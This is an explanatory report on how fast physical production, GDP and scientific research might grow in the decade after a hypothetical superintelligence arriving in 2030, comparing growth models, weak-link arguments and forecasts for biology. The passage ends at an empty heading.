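# If superintelligence arrives by 2030, what could be built by 2040? Timelines for physical and economic change

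## The question, the terms and the arithmetic of doubling

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, from mathematics and engineering design to planning and negotiation. Most writing on the subject concerns when such a system might arrive and whether people could keep control of it. A further question is how long it would then take for laboratories, factories and power stations to produce much more than they do now, and how much of that increase could happen within ten years.

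The answer is not obvious, because thinking and building happen at very different speeds. A developer can copy a finished program in minutes, but a utility that wants a second power station has to build it from scratch, just as it built the first.

This report assumes that superintelligence arrives in 2030 and looks at the results in 2040. The first date is a premise, and the report discusses its likelihood later, with the published forecasts. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects very fast growth once AI can do human work, yet he writes that nobody knows whether even that lesser milestone falls in 2030 or 2050. If superintelligence arrives later, most of the reasoning still applies, since it concerns the interval after arrival. But the starting conditions would differ, because a world that got superintelligence in 2045 would probably start with more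 robots and power lines than the world of 2030.

### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, defines it as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) defines it by performance alone, as AI that reaches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system could meet the second definition but cost more per hour than the people it matched, which would give employers little reason to switch. The rest of this report uses Binder's definition because it is more useful for economics.

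A superintelligent system would by definition have the abilities of AGI, but it might be expensive at first. Binder thinks this phase would be short because the cost of a given level of AI capability falls quickly. He argues that an AGI that initially cost as much as human wages would cost a fraction of that a year later. He is extrapolating from jobs such as transcription and routine translation, which is a narrow basis for a claim about all cognitive work.

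Neither definition requires the AI to have a body. Full automation means that machines can do every task needed to produce physical goods, including more machines. These tasks include mining, smelting, construction and assembly. Binder points out that whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters does not affect how fast machines can multiply.

Once machines can build more machines without human labour, physical production could compound, with each round of output enlarging the next. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its publisher Forethought calls a rough research note, uses the term "industrial explosion" for a fast version of this process. The term is modelled on the older idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Forethought's researchers envisage a set of factories that can together reproduce the whole set, with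 some making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

These milestones could fall years apart. Forethought expects the industrial explosion to start later than the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly at first, for several reasons. Office work leaves behind documents and meeting notes that developers can train on, while data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. The technologies also improve at different rates. Forethought estimates that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years and that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, for a combined doubling time of about eight months. For robots it guesses one to four years, though this range is uncertain. A firmer reason is that once a developer has trained a powerful AI system, millions of copies can run at once, whereas factories would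 need years to make millions of robots even with a perfected design.

Binder sees a smaller gap in skill. He argues that an AI that could do every remote job would already have mastered real-time control and spatial reasoning, and so could operate machinery. Human operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, which suggests that fairly simple hardware can do skilled work when a competent operator controls it. If he is right, the wait between AGI and full automation is mostly the time it takes to build the machines, hardly any of which exist yet.

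His argument also assumes only AGI and the production methods of 2017. So superintelligence is not strictly necessary for an industrial explosion, though it should make one easier to start.

### From cognitive work to the wider economy

Suppose that in 2030 a superintelligent system starts working on better batteries. Cognitive work grows first. The system's developer runs more copies of it, and within days they have proposed many new cell chemistries.

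Research comes next and is slower, because someone has to make the battery cells and then charge and discharge them for months to see how they age. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect similar differences across science, with fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, speeding up far more than fields that depend on slow or costly experiments, such as drug development.

Meanwhile the AI can direct people. Workers in existing battery plants could carry phones whose cameras and microphones let the AI follow their work and advise them. Forethought puts this stage before robot factories because this stage needs advances only in cognitive ability. Robots then take over tasks from those workers as fast as manufacturers can build the robots.

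Industry becomes self-expanding when machines can do every job in the battery plant and in the mines and machine shops that supply it. The machines built each year then help build the next year's. The full effect reaches the wider economy last, once cheap batteries have increased what households can afford and regulators and buyers have decided what they will accept.

The delays at these links partly overlap, since a company can order robots while its chemists are still testing cells. But some have to run one after another, which greatly affects the state of the world in 2040, as the arithmetic shows.

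### The arithmetic

A quantity that grows at a continuous rate g per year is e^(gt) times its starting size after t years. Setting that multiple equal to 2 gives the doubling time T:

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g

and the growth over t years is then 2^(t/T).

Official statistics instead report r, the percentage change from one year to the next, which converts to g = ln(1 + r). The two are nearly the same at 3% a year, but when r is 30%, g is about 0.26. Putting 0.30 into the formula by mistake gives 20-fold growth over a decade instead of the correct 14-fold.

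| Growth from one year to the next | Continuous rate g | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.03 | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 30% | 0.26 | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 41% | 0.35 | 2 years | 32 times |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1 year | 1,024 times |

The top row is roughly the world economy today, and the bottom row is roughly Binder's estimate for the physical output of a fully automated economy.

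One industry, solar power, already grows at close to the rate in the second row. According to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), the world's solar panels generated 256 terawatt-hours (TWh; one is a billion kilowatt-hours) in 2015 and 2,778 TWh in 2025. Output grew nearly 11-fold in ten years, or about 27% a year, doubling in just under three years. Solar manufacturers could grow this fast because they were a small part of a large economy and could draw workers, glass and silicon from the rest of it. An entire economy growing at 27% a year would have no larger economy to draw on.

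Fast doubling also makes the starting date very important. If output begins to double every year in 2030, it is 1,024 times larger by 2040. If the doubling begins in 2035, output is 32 times larger, and if it begins in 2037, 8 times. At 3% annual growth, by contrast, losing the first five years of growth leaves the economy only 14% smaller. Binder calls a few years of delay in adopting the technology a rounding error next to the uncertainty about when AGI arrives. That is fair if the question is whether an industrial explosion happens at all. But if the arrival date is fixed at 2030, each year of delay halves output in 2040.

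The effect of each doubling also depends on what is doubling. An automated sector that starts at 1% of the size of the economy around it needs between six and seven doublings to match that economy, and people outside the sector might notice little for most of that time.

### Physical output and GDP

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of everything an economy produces for final use. Statisticians need prices to add together different goods and services, such as chairs and haircuts. This works well while prices change slowly but badly when machines make some goods almost free.

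A hypothetical economy produces 50 chairs and 50 haircuts a year, each selling for $10, so its GDP is $1,000. Automation then raises chair production 20-fold, to 1,000, and the price of a chair falls to 50 cents. Barbers still give 50 haircuts a year at $10 each. How much has the economy grown?

How much the economy has grown depends on the prices used to value the chairs and haircuts. At the old prices, the new output is worth $10,500, so the economy is 10.5 times larger. At the new prices, the new output is worth $1,000 and the old output would have been worth $525, so it is 1.9 times larger. Total spending is still $1,000. Statisticians often compromise by taking the geometric mean of the two ratios, which is about 4.5.

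Binder partly avoids the problem by forecasting physical output, meaning the amount of goods, energy and buildings produced, without converting it to GDP. He adds that military power, jobs and material abundance depend more on how much gets built than on its price in dollars. This is a reasonable choice, but adding steel to computer chips still requires weights. The weights make no difference only when every industry grows by the same proportion. If barbers had also given 20 times as many haircuts, either set of prices would have given a 20-fold rise. Binder's headline growth rate describes an economy in which every industry grows at the same rate, but in a real economy, industries would grow at different rates on the way to that state.

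GDP can still be a better guide than physical production to how people live. Someone who owns enough chairs and mostly wants haircuts does not become 20 times richer when chair production rises 20-fold. An economist who forecasts modest GDP growth and an engineer who forecasts a huge rise in physical production could therefore, in principle, both be right about the same decade.

### Where the world stands now

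World output in 2025 was about $118 trillion at market exchange rates, according to the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April. The IMF's revised growth figures from October, as reported in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026), are 3.5% for 2025, 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. At those rates the world economy doubles every 20 to 23 years. The April forecasts run to 2031, a year after the assumed arrival of superintelligence, and they show no jump in growth, which is 3.1% that year.

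Electricity is a better gauge of physical activity because its unit never changes. Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026) reports Ember's estimate that world demand rose 2.8% in 2025 to 31,779 TWh. Ember's figures for renewables, 10,730 TWh or 33.8% of the total, imply nearly the same amount of generation. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts consumption lower, at 28,600 TWh, probably because it leaves out power lost on the way to customers. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that generation rose by over 850 TWh, about the same as the rise in demand that Ember estimates.

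The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that demand growth will speed up a little, to 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. An earlier IEA projection, summarised in the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*, averages 3.6% a year from 2026 to 2030. At that rate, Ember's total would reach about 38,000 TWh in 2030, which is a fair estimate of the starting point for any faster growth.

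The remaining baseline is the savings rate, the share of output invested rather than consumed. The official measure is gross capital formation, which the World Bank's *Gross capital formation (% of GDP)* defines as spending on fixed assets, inventories and valuables, less disposals. Recent world figures are hard to find. IndexMundi's *World* page, which republishes the bank's data, lists 26.4% of GDP for 2020. Factshot's *How much of the economy goes to investment?* republishes the same series up to 2024, and lists 21.8% for the United States and 40.6% for China.

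These shares are gross, so they include spending that replaces what has worn out. Binder reckons that replacement takes up most investment today, which on the American figure would leave less than 11% of output to add to the stock of machines and buildings. He attributes this to a shortage of workers, since there is little point in building a factory that nobody is free to staff. China partly fits that account. It invests nearly twice the American share of its output, and by the IMF's April figures it grew 5% in 2025, more than double the American rate. Even at that pace, its output would take 14 years to double.

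## What growth models predict when machines replace labour

The standard economic explanation for why rich economies grow by 2% or 3% a year, and not by 30%, is a shortage of workers, which Binder also blames for low investment. The same explanation implies that growth could be much faster if machines did the workers' jobs. How much faster depends on what machine labour costs, and on whether any necessary jobs remain that only people can do.

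### Why labour limits growth today

Suppose a clothing workshop has ten sewing machines and ten tailors. If the owner buys ten more machines, output rises a little, because each tailor can keep a second machine threaded for a different stitch, but it doesn't come close to doubling. Another ten machines would add even less. To double output, the owner would need ten more tailors as well as ten more machines. In a country where nearly everyone has a job, those tailors would have to leave other businesses.

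Economists often write this relationship as

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology, which covers everything that lets the same machines and workers produce more. The exponent a is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put it at 0.35 on average for American private business between 1950 and 2023.

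With that value, doubling capital while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 27%, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 2.2. But ten times as many machines also need ten times as many replacements each year. As capital accumulates, replacement takes a growing share of investment, until nothing is left for expansion. From then on, output can rise only with more workers or better technology.

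### When capital can supply the labour

Now suppose the owner can buy AI systems and robots that do everything the tailors do. Labour has become one more thing that investment can add to. If the owner always spends the same fraction of the budget on machine workers, doubling the total doubles both K and L. The two exponents add up to 1, so output doubles too, and the formula reduces to

Y = B K

Here K counts all capital, including the machine workers, and B is the output that one unit of capital yields in a year. B rises with the level of technology A, and also with the amount of work that a dollar's worth of machine labour can do. Diminishing returns have disappeared, and the economy grows at the rate

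g = (savings rate × B) − depreciation rate

where the depreciation rate is the share of capital that wears out each year.

Jones and Tonetti's simulations start with a savings rate of 20%, depreciation of 5% and capital worth 2.5 years of output, which makes B equal to 0.4. With those values, the formula gives g = 0.03, about the growth rate of today's world economy. So full automation does not by itself guarantee faster growth. If each dollar of capital still produced only 40 cents of output a year, an automated economy would grow at only 3%, though it could do so forever without any new workers.

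With the same savings rate, a dollar of capital would have to yield about $1.55 a year for output to grow 30% from one year to the next, and about $3.70 a year for output to double every year. Growth this fast therefore requires machine labour to be cheap as well as capable.

Better technology also has a more lasting effect on growth in this economy. At present, an invention that makes all production more efficient raises growth for a while, until diminishing returns bring it back down. With full automation, returns don't diminish, so if inventions doubled B from 1.55 to 3.1, annual growth would rise from 30% to 77% and stay there.

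If machines also do the research, extra output pays for more machine researchers, whose inventions raise B further. This second loop keeps growth accelerating, and in some versions of the model output becomes infinite on a definite date. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the formula must stop applying before that date.

### Who has made the argument, and with what numbers

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the literature on this idea. The economist Robin Hanson made an early attempt to quantify it in 2001. In his model, AI systems are expensive at first and do only the tasks where they have the greatest advantage over people, but they eventually do most jobs. Output grows by 4.3% a year before the transition, doubling about every 16 years, and by around 40% a year after it, doubling about every two years. The later rate is close to the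 rate at which computing capacity was improving.

In 2020, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek surveyed economic models of AI, whose predictions ranged from moderately faster growth to infinite output in finite time. The predictions depended on how easily capital could replace labour and on whether AI also sped up research.

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy added a historical argument. For most of history, better farming fed more people, who came up with more ideas, including better ways to farm, so growth accelerated over the centuries. This feedback loop broke around 1900, when richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors. AI could restore the loop, since a richer economy can build more AI systems. Davidson defined explosive growth as world output growing more than 30% a year, and tentatively gave it a 30%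 chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

Erdil and Besiroglu keep the 30% threshold and offer three arguments of their own. The first concerns research. Suppose that doubling all the inputs to production, with technology unchanged, multiplies output by 2^β. If copying every factory exactly doubled output, β would be 1. Doubling the resources that go into research also improves technology, which eventually multiplies output by a further 2^0.32, on the best estimate for the United States. Growth therefore accelerates if β is above 0.68, because β + 0.32 is then greater than 1. Shortages of land or minerals could pull β well below 1 without preventing this acceleration.

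Their second argument needs no inventions at all. They calculate that growth would exceed 30% a year if

cost of one machine worker ≤ $150,000 × (savings rate)^(10/7)

The cost estimate is based on a best guess that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations per second. Hardware with that capacity cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that cost, a savings rate of 20% is enough, which is roughly the current US rate. Long delays between investment and results reduce the growth rate only slightly.

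The $15,000 per machine worker pays for chips and electricity but not for a body. If half of the machine workers also needed a $50,000 robot, the average cost would be $40,000 and the required savings rate would rise from 20% to 40%, about the level in China. The formula also assumes that equipment wears out slowly. If chips lasted only five years, the required savings rate would be about 30% even without the robots.

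If matching a person took ten times as much computation as the brain estimate implies, the economy would have to save everything it produced. But the amount of computation a dollar buys roughly doubles every two years, which would offset a tenfold error in about seven years. So the result is plausible for the 2030s but depends heavily on the price of robots.

The third argument is that automating many tasks within a short period would itself cause a surge in output, though perhaps a temporary one.

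Erdil and Besiroglu then consider nine counterarguments, including regulation, scarce land and energy, the difficulty of making AI systems do what their developers intend, slow automation, and customers who prefer human-made goods. They think regulation could hold growth back, but only with lasting global cooperation. They complain that many of the other objections aren't quantified. For example, a critic may say that energy will run short without calculating how much growth is possible before it does. This complaint is reasonable, but they acknowledge that their own models have never been tested on an economy anything like the one they describe. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about 50%.

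Epoch AI, the research organisation where both worked, later built a more detailed model. *GATE* (2025) models how spending on computation produces more capable AI, how AI gradually takes over tasks, and how the economy grows as investment responds to returns. It also includes the added cost of expanding quickly, which the simple formula ignores. Its growth rates depend on assumptions that users can change in an online version, so it is more useful for comparing assumptions than for forecasting.

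### Does everything depend on an exponent of exactly 1?

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), the economist Samuel Hammond objects that these results are a trivial consequence of "knife-edge" assumptions. Output is proportional to capital only if the exponent on capital is exactly 1. If the exponent is slightly lower, diminishing returns eventually bring growth down, and if it is slightly higher, output becomes infinite in finite time. Nobody can measure the exponent precisely enough to know whether it is above or below 1.

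He is right about the long run, but a decade may be too short for the difference to matter much. If an automated economy's capital initially grows by 30% a year, with no depreciation and no new inventions, an exponent of exactly 1 makes output 14 times larger after ten years. With an exponent of 0.9 it is 8 times larger, and with 1.1 it is 28 times larger. After a century the difference is extreme. Capital still grows by 30% a year with an exponent of 1, but by only about 7% with 0.9. With 1.1, its growth rate has become infinite long before then.

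So an error in the exponent would have to be large to change whether the 2030s are a period of fast growth. With an exponent of 0.68 and no new inventions, for example, output would less than quadruple over the decade.

Hammond also doubts the research loop. He cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing steadily. He expects the benefit from additional research, the 0.32 in Erdil and Besiroglu's argument, to shrink towards zero unless there is a major breakthrough. If it does, growth would not keep accelerating. But Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument doesn't depend on research, so an economy could still grow at a steady 30% a year by making more of the machines it already had.

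His example of diminishing returns is Qatar, where a nearly unlimited supply of migrant workers makes each additional worker worth very little to employers. The original formula predicts this when labour grows and capital does not. In the automated economy both grow together, so the example applies only if something else, such as land, stays fixed.

Weak demand could also limit growth. Hammond points out that a pizzeria can keep cutting its costs by growing, but eventually its customers have had enough pizza. He argues that if owners spent all their income on building more capital, production would outrun what anyone wanted to consume and profits would collapse. The growth in the models does not depend on owners doing this. At a savings rate of 20%, people consume the other 80% of output, so consumption grows as fast as production. But people, companies or governments would have to want 14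 times as much as before, which is easier to imagine for housing, energy and weapons than for pizza.

Hammond himself expects AI to cause a faster but temporary period of growth, and finds it hard to imagine a sustained 30%.

### Weak links and the cost disease

The models discussed so far all assume that machines can do all or nearly all necessary tasks. In 2019 work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, AI takes over more and more tasks, but the remaining ones can hold growth down even when automation is almost complete. Explosive growth is still possible if AI fully automates both the production of goods and the research behind them.

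Their argument builds on the economist William Baumol's "cost disease". A barber today gives about as many haircuts an hour as a barber did a century ago, yet earns far more, because barbershops have to pay enough to keep their staff from leaving for better jobs. Haircuts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods, and spending shifts towards the things that are hardest to produce more efficiently.

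Hammond gives the example of baristas in Washington, DC, who earn $17.47 an hour plus tips, while the average wage in India is $2 to $3. Machines can already pour coffee, but rich customers still pay for a person to do it, so some jobs may stay human because people prefer it.

Jones and Tonetti call a task that holds back output a weak link. How much a weak link limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions. A car needs one engine and four wheels, for example, so extra wheels are useless without another engine. When σ is between 0 and 1, doing more of one task helps somewhat, but output stays finite however much of that task is done. When σ is 1 or more, an unlimited amount of a single task would be enough to make output infinite.

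The history of computing is some evidence that σ is below 1. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, according to Jones and Tonetti, but the share of American business income that goes to computing has fallen from a peak of 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that companies spent a smaller share of their income on it even though they used far more.

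Estimates of how easily capital as a whole replaces labour mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ for individual tasks must be lower still, and they use 0.3. All these estimates come from economies where the proportions of capital and labour changed gradually, so they are weaker evidence about what happens when one input becomes almost free.

### What happens if one task in 20 stays human?

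The effect of automation on total output depends heavily on σ. Suppose people start out doing every task in an economy, spread evenly across the tasks, and total output is 1. Machines then take over all but a share s of the tasks and can do an unlimited amount of each task they take over.

When σ is 0.5, total output is 1 divided by the average of 1/q, where q is the amount done of each task. Suppose humans still do one task in 20, so s is 0.05. For those tasks q is still 1, so 1/q is also 1, while for the automated tasks q is infinite and 1/q is zero. The average of 1/q is therefore 0.05, and output rises to 1/0.05 = 20.

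This leaves 95% of the workforce with nothing to do. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has 20 times as many workers as before, and q rises to 20. The average of 1/q falls to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and output rises to 400, which is 1/s².

For other values of σ below 1, output rises by a factor of (1/s)^(σ/(1−σ)) if workers stay put and (1/s)^(1/(1−σ)) if they move.

| Share of tasks that stays human | σ | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move |
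|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 20 | 400 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

Binder replies to the weak-link objection that output could grow 20-fold even if people still had to do one task in 20. This figure is in the top row of the table, and it assumes that tasks can't substitute for one another and that displaced workers move into the remaining jobs. Ruling out substitution is conservative, since any σ above 0 would give a larger number, but the assumption about workers is less so, because the same row gives no growth if nobody moves. The 20-fold figure therefore depends on whether former accountants and lorry drivers can learn the remaining jobs and do them as well as the people already there.

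It also assumes that machines can do as much of the other 19 tasks as the economy needs. A 20-fold increase in each is enough for the top row, but the larger figures require much more. With σ at 0.5 and workers who move, output would rise 83-fold if machines did 100 times as much of every automated task, and it would rise 400-fold only if machines were unlimited.

The 20-fold ceiling limits how large the economy can get but doesn't determine how fast it gets there. An economy that doubled every year would reach it in a little over four years. After that, it could grow only as fast as the population grew, people got better at the remaining tasks, or machines took over some of those tasks too.

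The bottom half of the table is closer to what superintelligence could achieve without robots. If half of all tasks still need people, unlimited thinking multiplies output by at most 4 in these examples. Jones and Tonetti do a similar calculation using shares of GDP. If work done at a computer accounts for a third of GDP, as they assume, an infinite amount of it would raise GDP by only 18% when σ is 0.3, or by 50% when σ is 0.5. Software is about 2% of GDP, and an infinite amount of it would add 2% or less.

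These figures assume that displaced workers don't move to other work, and they exclude the effects of anything the AI might invent. For example, the calculation holds fixed the share of tasks that need people, but an AI that designed a cheap, capable robot would reduce that share.

### What the history of automation shows

Jones and Tonetti study American data going back to 1950 to find out how fast weak links disappear. In their model, a firm can use either people or machines for each task and picks whichever is cheaper. The two cost the same when the firm switches, so the gain comes only afterwards, because machines improve quickly and people do not. For example, a graduate today is probably not much better at inverting a matrix by hand than a graduate was in 1950.

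Official statistics do not record which tasks machines have taken over, or when, so the economists asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when each was automated. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

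On these figures, the productivity of machines grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people. If firms had kept using people for every task that people did in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in productivity since then would not have happened. (Productivity here means output per unit of capital and labour combined, which grew by 1.2% a year.)

The estimated share of past productivity growth due to automation varies widely between versions of the work. A January draft by Jones and Tonetti put it at 134%, meaning that productivity would have fallen without further automation. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts it at "around half". The January draft calls its use of ChatGPT to estimate the rate of automation the key weak link in the results. If the true rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the advantage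 of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. It seems safe to conclude that automation contributed a great deal to past growth, but not to rely on a precise figure.

### The simulated path to 2040

Jones and Tonetti then run the model forward from 2020 with two different speeds of automation. In both, machines gradually take over production and research, so automation leads to more inventions, which lead to more automation.

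If automation proceeds at the speed seen in private business as a whole, the economy changes very little for decades. The January draft put income per person only 4% above its old trend in 2040 and 19% above it in 2060. The March version puts the 2060 figure at 13%. For about 75 years, it makes hardly any difference whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of them forever.

The faster simulation assumes that machines in every industry improve as quickly as they have in computer manufacturing. In the most recent figures, from Jones's May talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth starts at 4.7% a year and reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. Income per person in 2040 is about 3.2 times what it would have been on the old trend. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

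However, American growth did not jump to 4.7% in 2020. If the same acceleration began in 2030, when superintelligence is assumed to arrive, growth in 2040 would be 7.3%. At that rate an economy doubles about every ten years, compared with every two or three years in the models of explosive growth.

The two drafts provide another test of Hammond's objection. Their model has its own knife edge, since growth explodes only if the strength of the feedback loop is above 1. For private business, this value was 1.40 in January and 0.95 in March, after the economists lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.3 and revised other estimates. The long-run forecast changed from infinite income after about 178 years to steady growth that eventually approaches 19% a year, but the forecast for the next few decades hardly changed.

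In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes weak links. Bayesian Investor, a pseudonymous blogger who heard Jones speak, makes a more specific criticism in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), arguing that σ stops mattering once robots can do general physical work, because the remaining weak links will then be things like energy rather than people. The blogger expects such robots around the end of this decade and growth of at least 30% by 2040.

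The general point is correct, and it holds in Jones and Tonetti's own model, where growth explodes once machines do everything. The date is much less certain. Bayesian Investor's date rests partly on the assumption that AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones. Bayesian Investor says that ordinary hardware engineering is now the main thing holding robots back, but this engineering could still take many years.

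The disagreement is therefore mostly about the speed of automation. At the historical rate of 1.7% a year, people would still do about 14% of tasks in 2040. To reduce that to 1%, machines would have to take over the remaining tasks more than 16 times as fast throughout the 2030s. American data since 1950 show no rate close to that, but superintelligence did not exist in that period.

Growth depends on which tasks still need people, as well as how many. In a working paper with the same title as his talk, Jones (2026) points out that computers invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert. Superintelligence could, by definition, make that decision too, which would remove the weak link. Jones and Tonetti give five examples of work that may stay human for decades: comforting a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten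 class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport.

Superintelligence should be able to handle the negotiation if the other side is willing to deal with it. Of the other four, only the wiring is needed to build a factory or a power station. The other three could hold back GDP but not the production of machines. A single task in mining or electrical installation that still needed people would be a more serious obstacle, because every new factory would have to wait for them.

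## Research and medicine: what more thinking can speed up and what must wait for experiments

Research has weak links of its own. A superintelligent chemist without a laboratory can only think, and most technologies need more than thought.

A new medicine starts with an idea, for example that blocking a certain protein would slow a disease. Chemists use simulations to predict which molecules would block it, then make the most promising ones and test them on cells and animals. Doctors give the best of these to patients in clinical trials, and a regulator decides whether the drug can go on sale.

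More thinking can greatly speed up the early steps of research, such as developing ideas and running simulations. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to match one year of its output, though they would also have revealed more about how each protein behaves. The later steps are limited by how long physical processes take. Cells take days to grow, and a trial of a year-long treatment lasts at least a year.

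Mathematics, by contrast, needs no experiments. An AI system can write a proof, have software check every line, and try again within minutes if a step fails. Superintelligence might therefore do decades of mathematics in its first year. The results would help physicists and programmers but wouldn't by themselves produce anything physical.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could still produce a century of technological progress in ten years. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because the computation available to run AI grows 2.5-fold and the effective computation used to train it, which also counts better algorithms, grows 10-fold. Once AI systems collectively match human researchers, total research effort would start to grow hundreds of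 times faster than it does now.

They convert effort into technology with the formula

growth rate of A = α S^λ / A^β

where A is again the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 68%, because some of them duplicate each other's work. They set β at 2.4, so each time technology doubles, the same effort yields progress about five times more slowly, because researchers have already found the easier ideas.

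If S grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year, which is roughly the normal pace. For technology to improve ten times faster immediately, S must jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, S must then grow by 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade, for a total increase of about 620-fold.

In the conservative scenario, AI research effort grows five-fold a year, or about ten million-fold in ten years. According to the formula, that growth would produce more than 300 years of normal progress.

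The formula so far leaves out experiments. To include them, MacAskill and Moorhouse give cognitive work a weight of 70%, based on the share of research budgets that pays for staff, and physical work and equipment the other 30%. If the amount of laboratory work stays fixed, cognitive effort has to grow about 10,000-fold instead of 620-fold, which is still far less than ten-million-fold. In the conservative scenario, better algorithms alone would provide that growth.

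However, this adjustment assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. If the elasticity were 0.5, with the same weights, unlimited thinking would multiply effective research effort by only 3.3 and the pace of progress by 2.5. Fitting a full century of progress into a decade would then also require nearly 190 times as much laboratory work. The result depends heavily on the elasticity, and nobody knows its value for research by superintelligent systems.

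In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse test a harsher version, in which extra researchers become less and less useful because progress has to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. Ten million times the research effort then makes progress about 13 times faster by the end of the decade, and they concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade no longer seems clear. The average speed-up over the ten years would be about 7-fold, which gives 70 years of progress, or less if ideas also get harder to find.

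They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, because AI systems could learn more from existing data and design much better experiments, and people could move into laboratory work until robots took over. They also point out that overall progress is an average, so very fast progress in mathematics and computer science could offset slow progress in medicine. But a century of progress that happened mostly in software would change the physical world much less than the last century did.

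### Amodei's forecast for biology

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who worked in biology and now runs the AI company Anthropic, estimates a similar speed using a different argument. He asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce, since an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He thinks biology is limited mainly by a shortage of good data and the time experiments take, and that the complexity of living things makes both problems worse. Laws and institutions add delays when trials begin. Over time, AI could get around some of these limits, for example by inventing cell experiments that replace slower animal ones.

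Amodei predicts that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, accounts for more than half of progress in the field. A small number of people make these discoveries, often years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Amodei thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers. CRISPR is an easy example to pick in hindsight, though, since bacteria have many odd features and most have not led to anything so useful.

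He is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in one year, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. If a discovery takes ten rounds of mouse experiments and each round lasts six months, the discovery will take five years even if an AI plans every round instantly. But hundreds of separate discoveries could proceed at the same time.

Amodei writes in a footnote that AI will keep getting smarter but that other limits will eventually reduce the effect. Some readers thought this too cautious. One commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that nobody can be confident these limits are fixed when AI could put more thought into them than civilisation has put into any subject. Another expected advanced nanotechnology or, failing that, humanlike robots to speed up experiments at least tenfold. Robots would help wherever a laboratory is short of technicians, but they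 wouldn't shorten experiments that have to wait for mice to age.

In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei keeps his earlier definition of "powerful AI" as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and writes that it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. If it arrives in 2030, his forecast for biology would come true between 2035 and 2040. He admits that he used no rigorous method to list the medical advances he expects, and as the head of an AI company he has a commercial interest in optimism.

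### One drug, from target to approval

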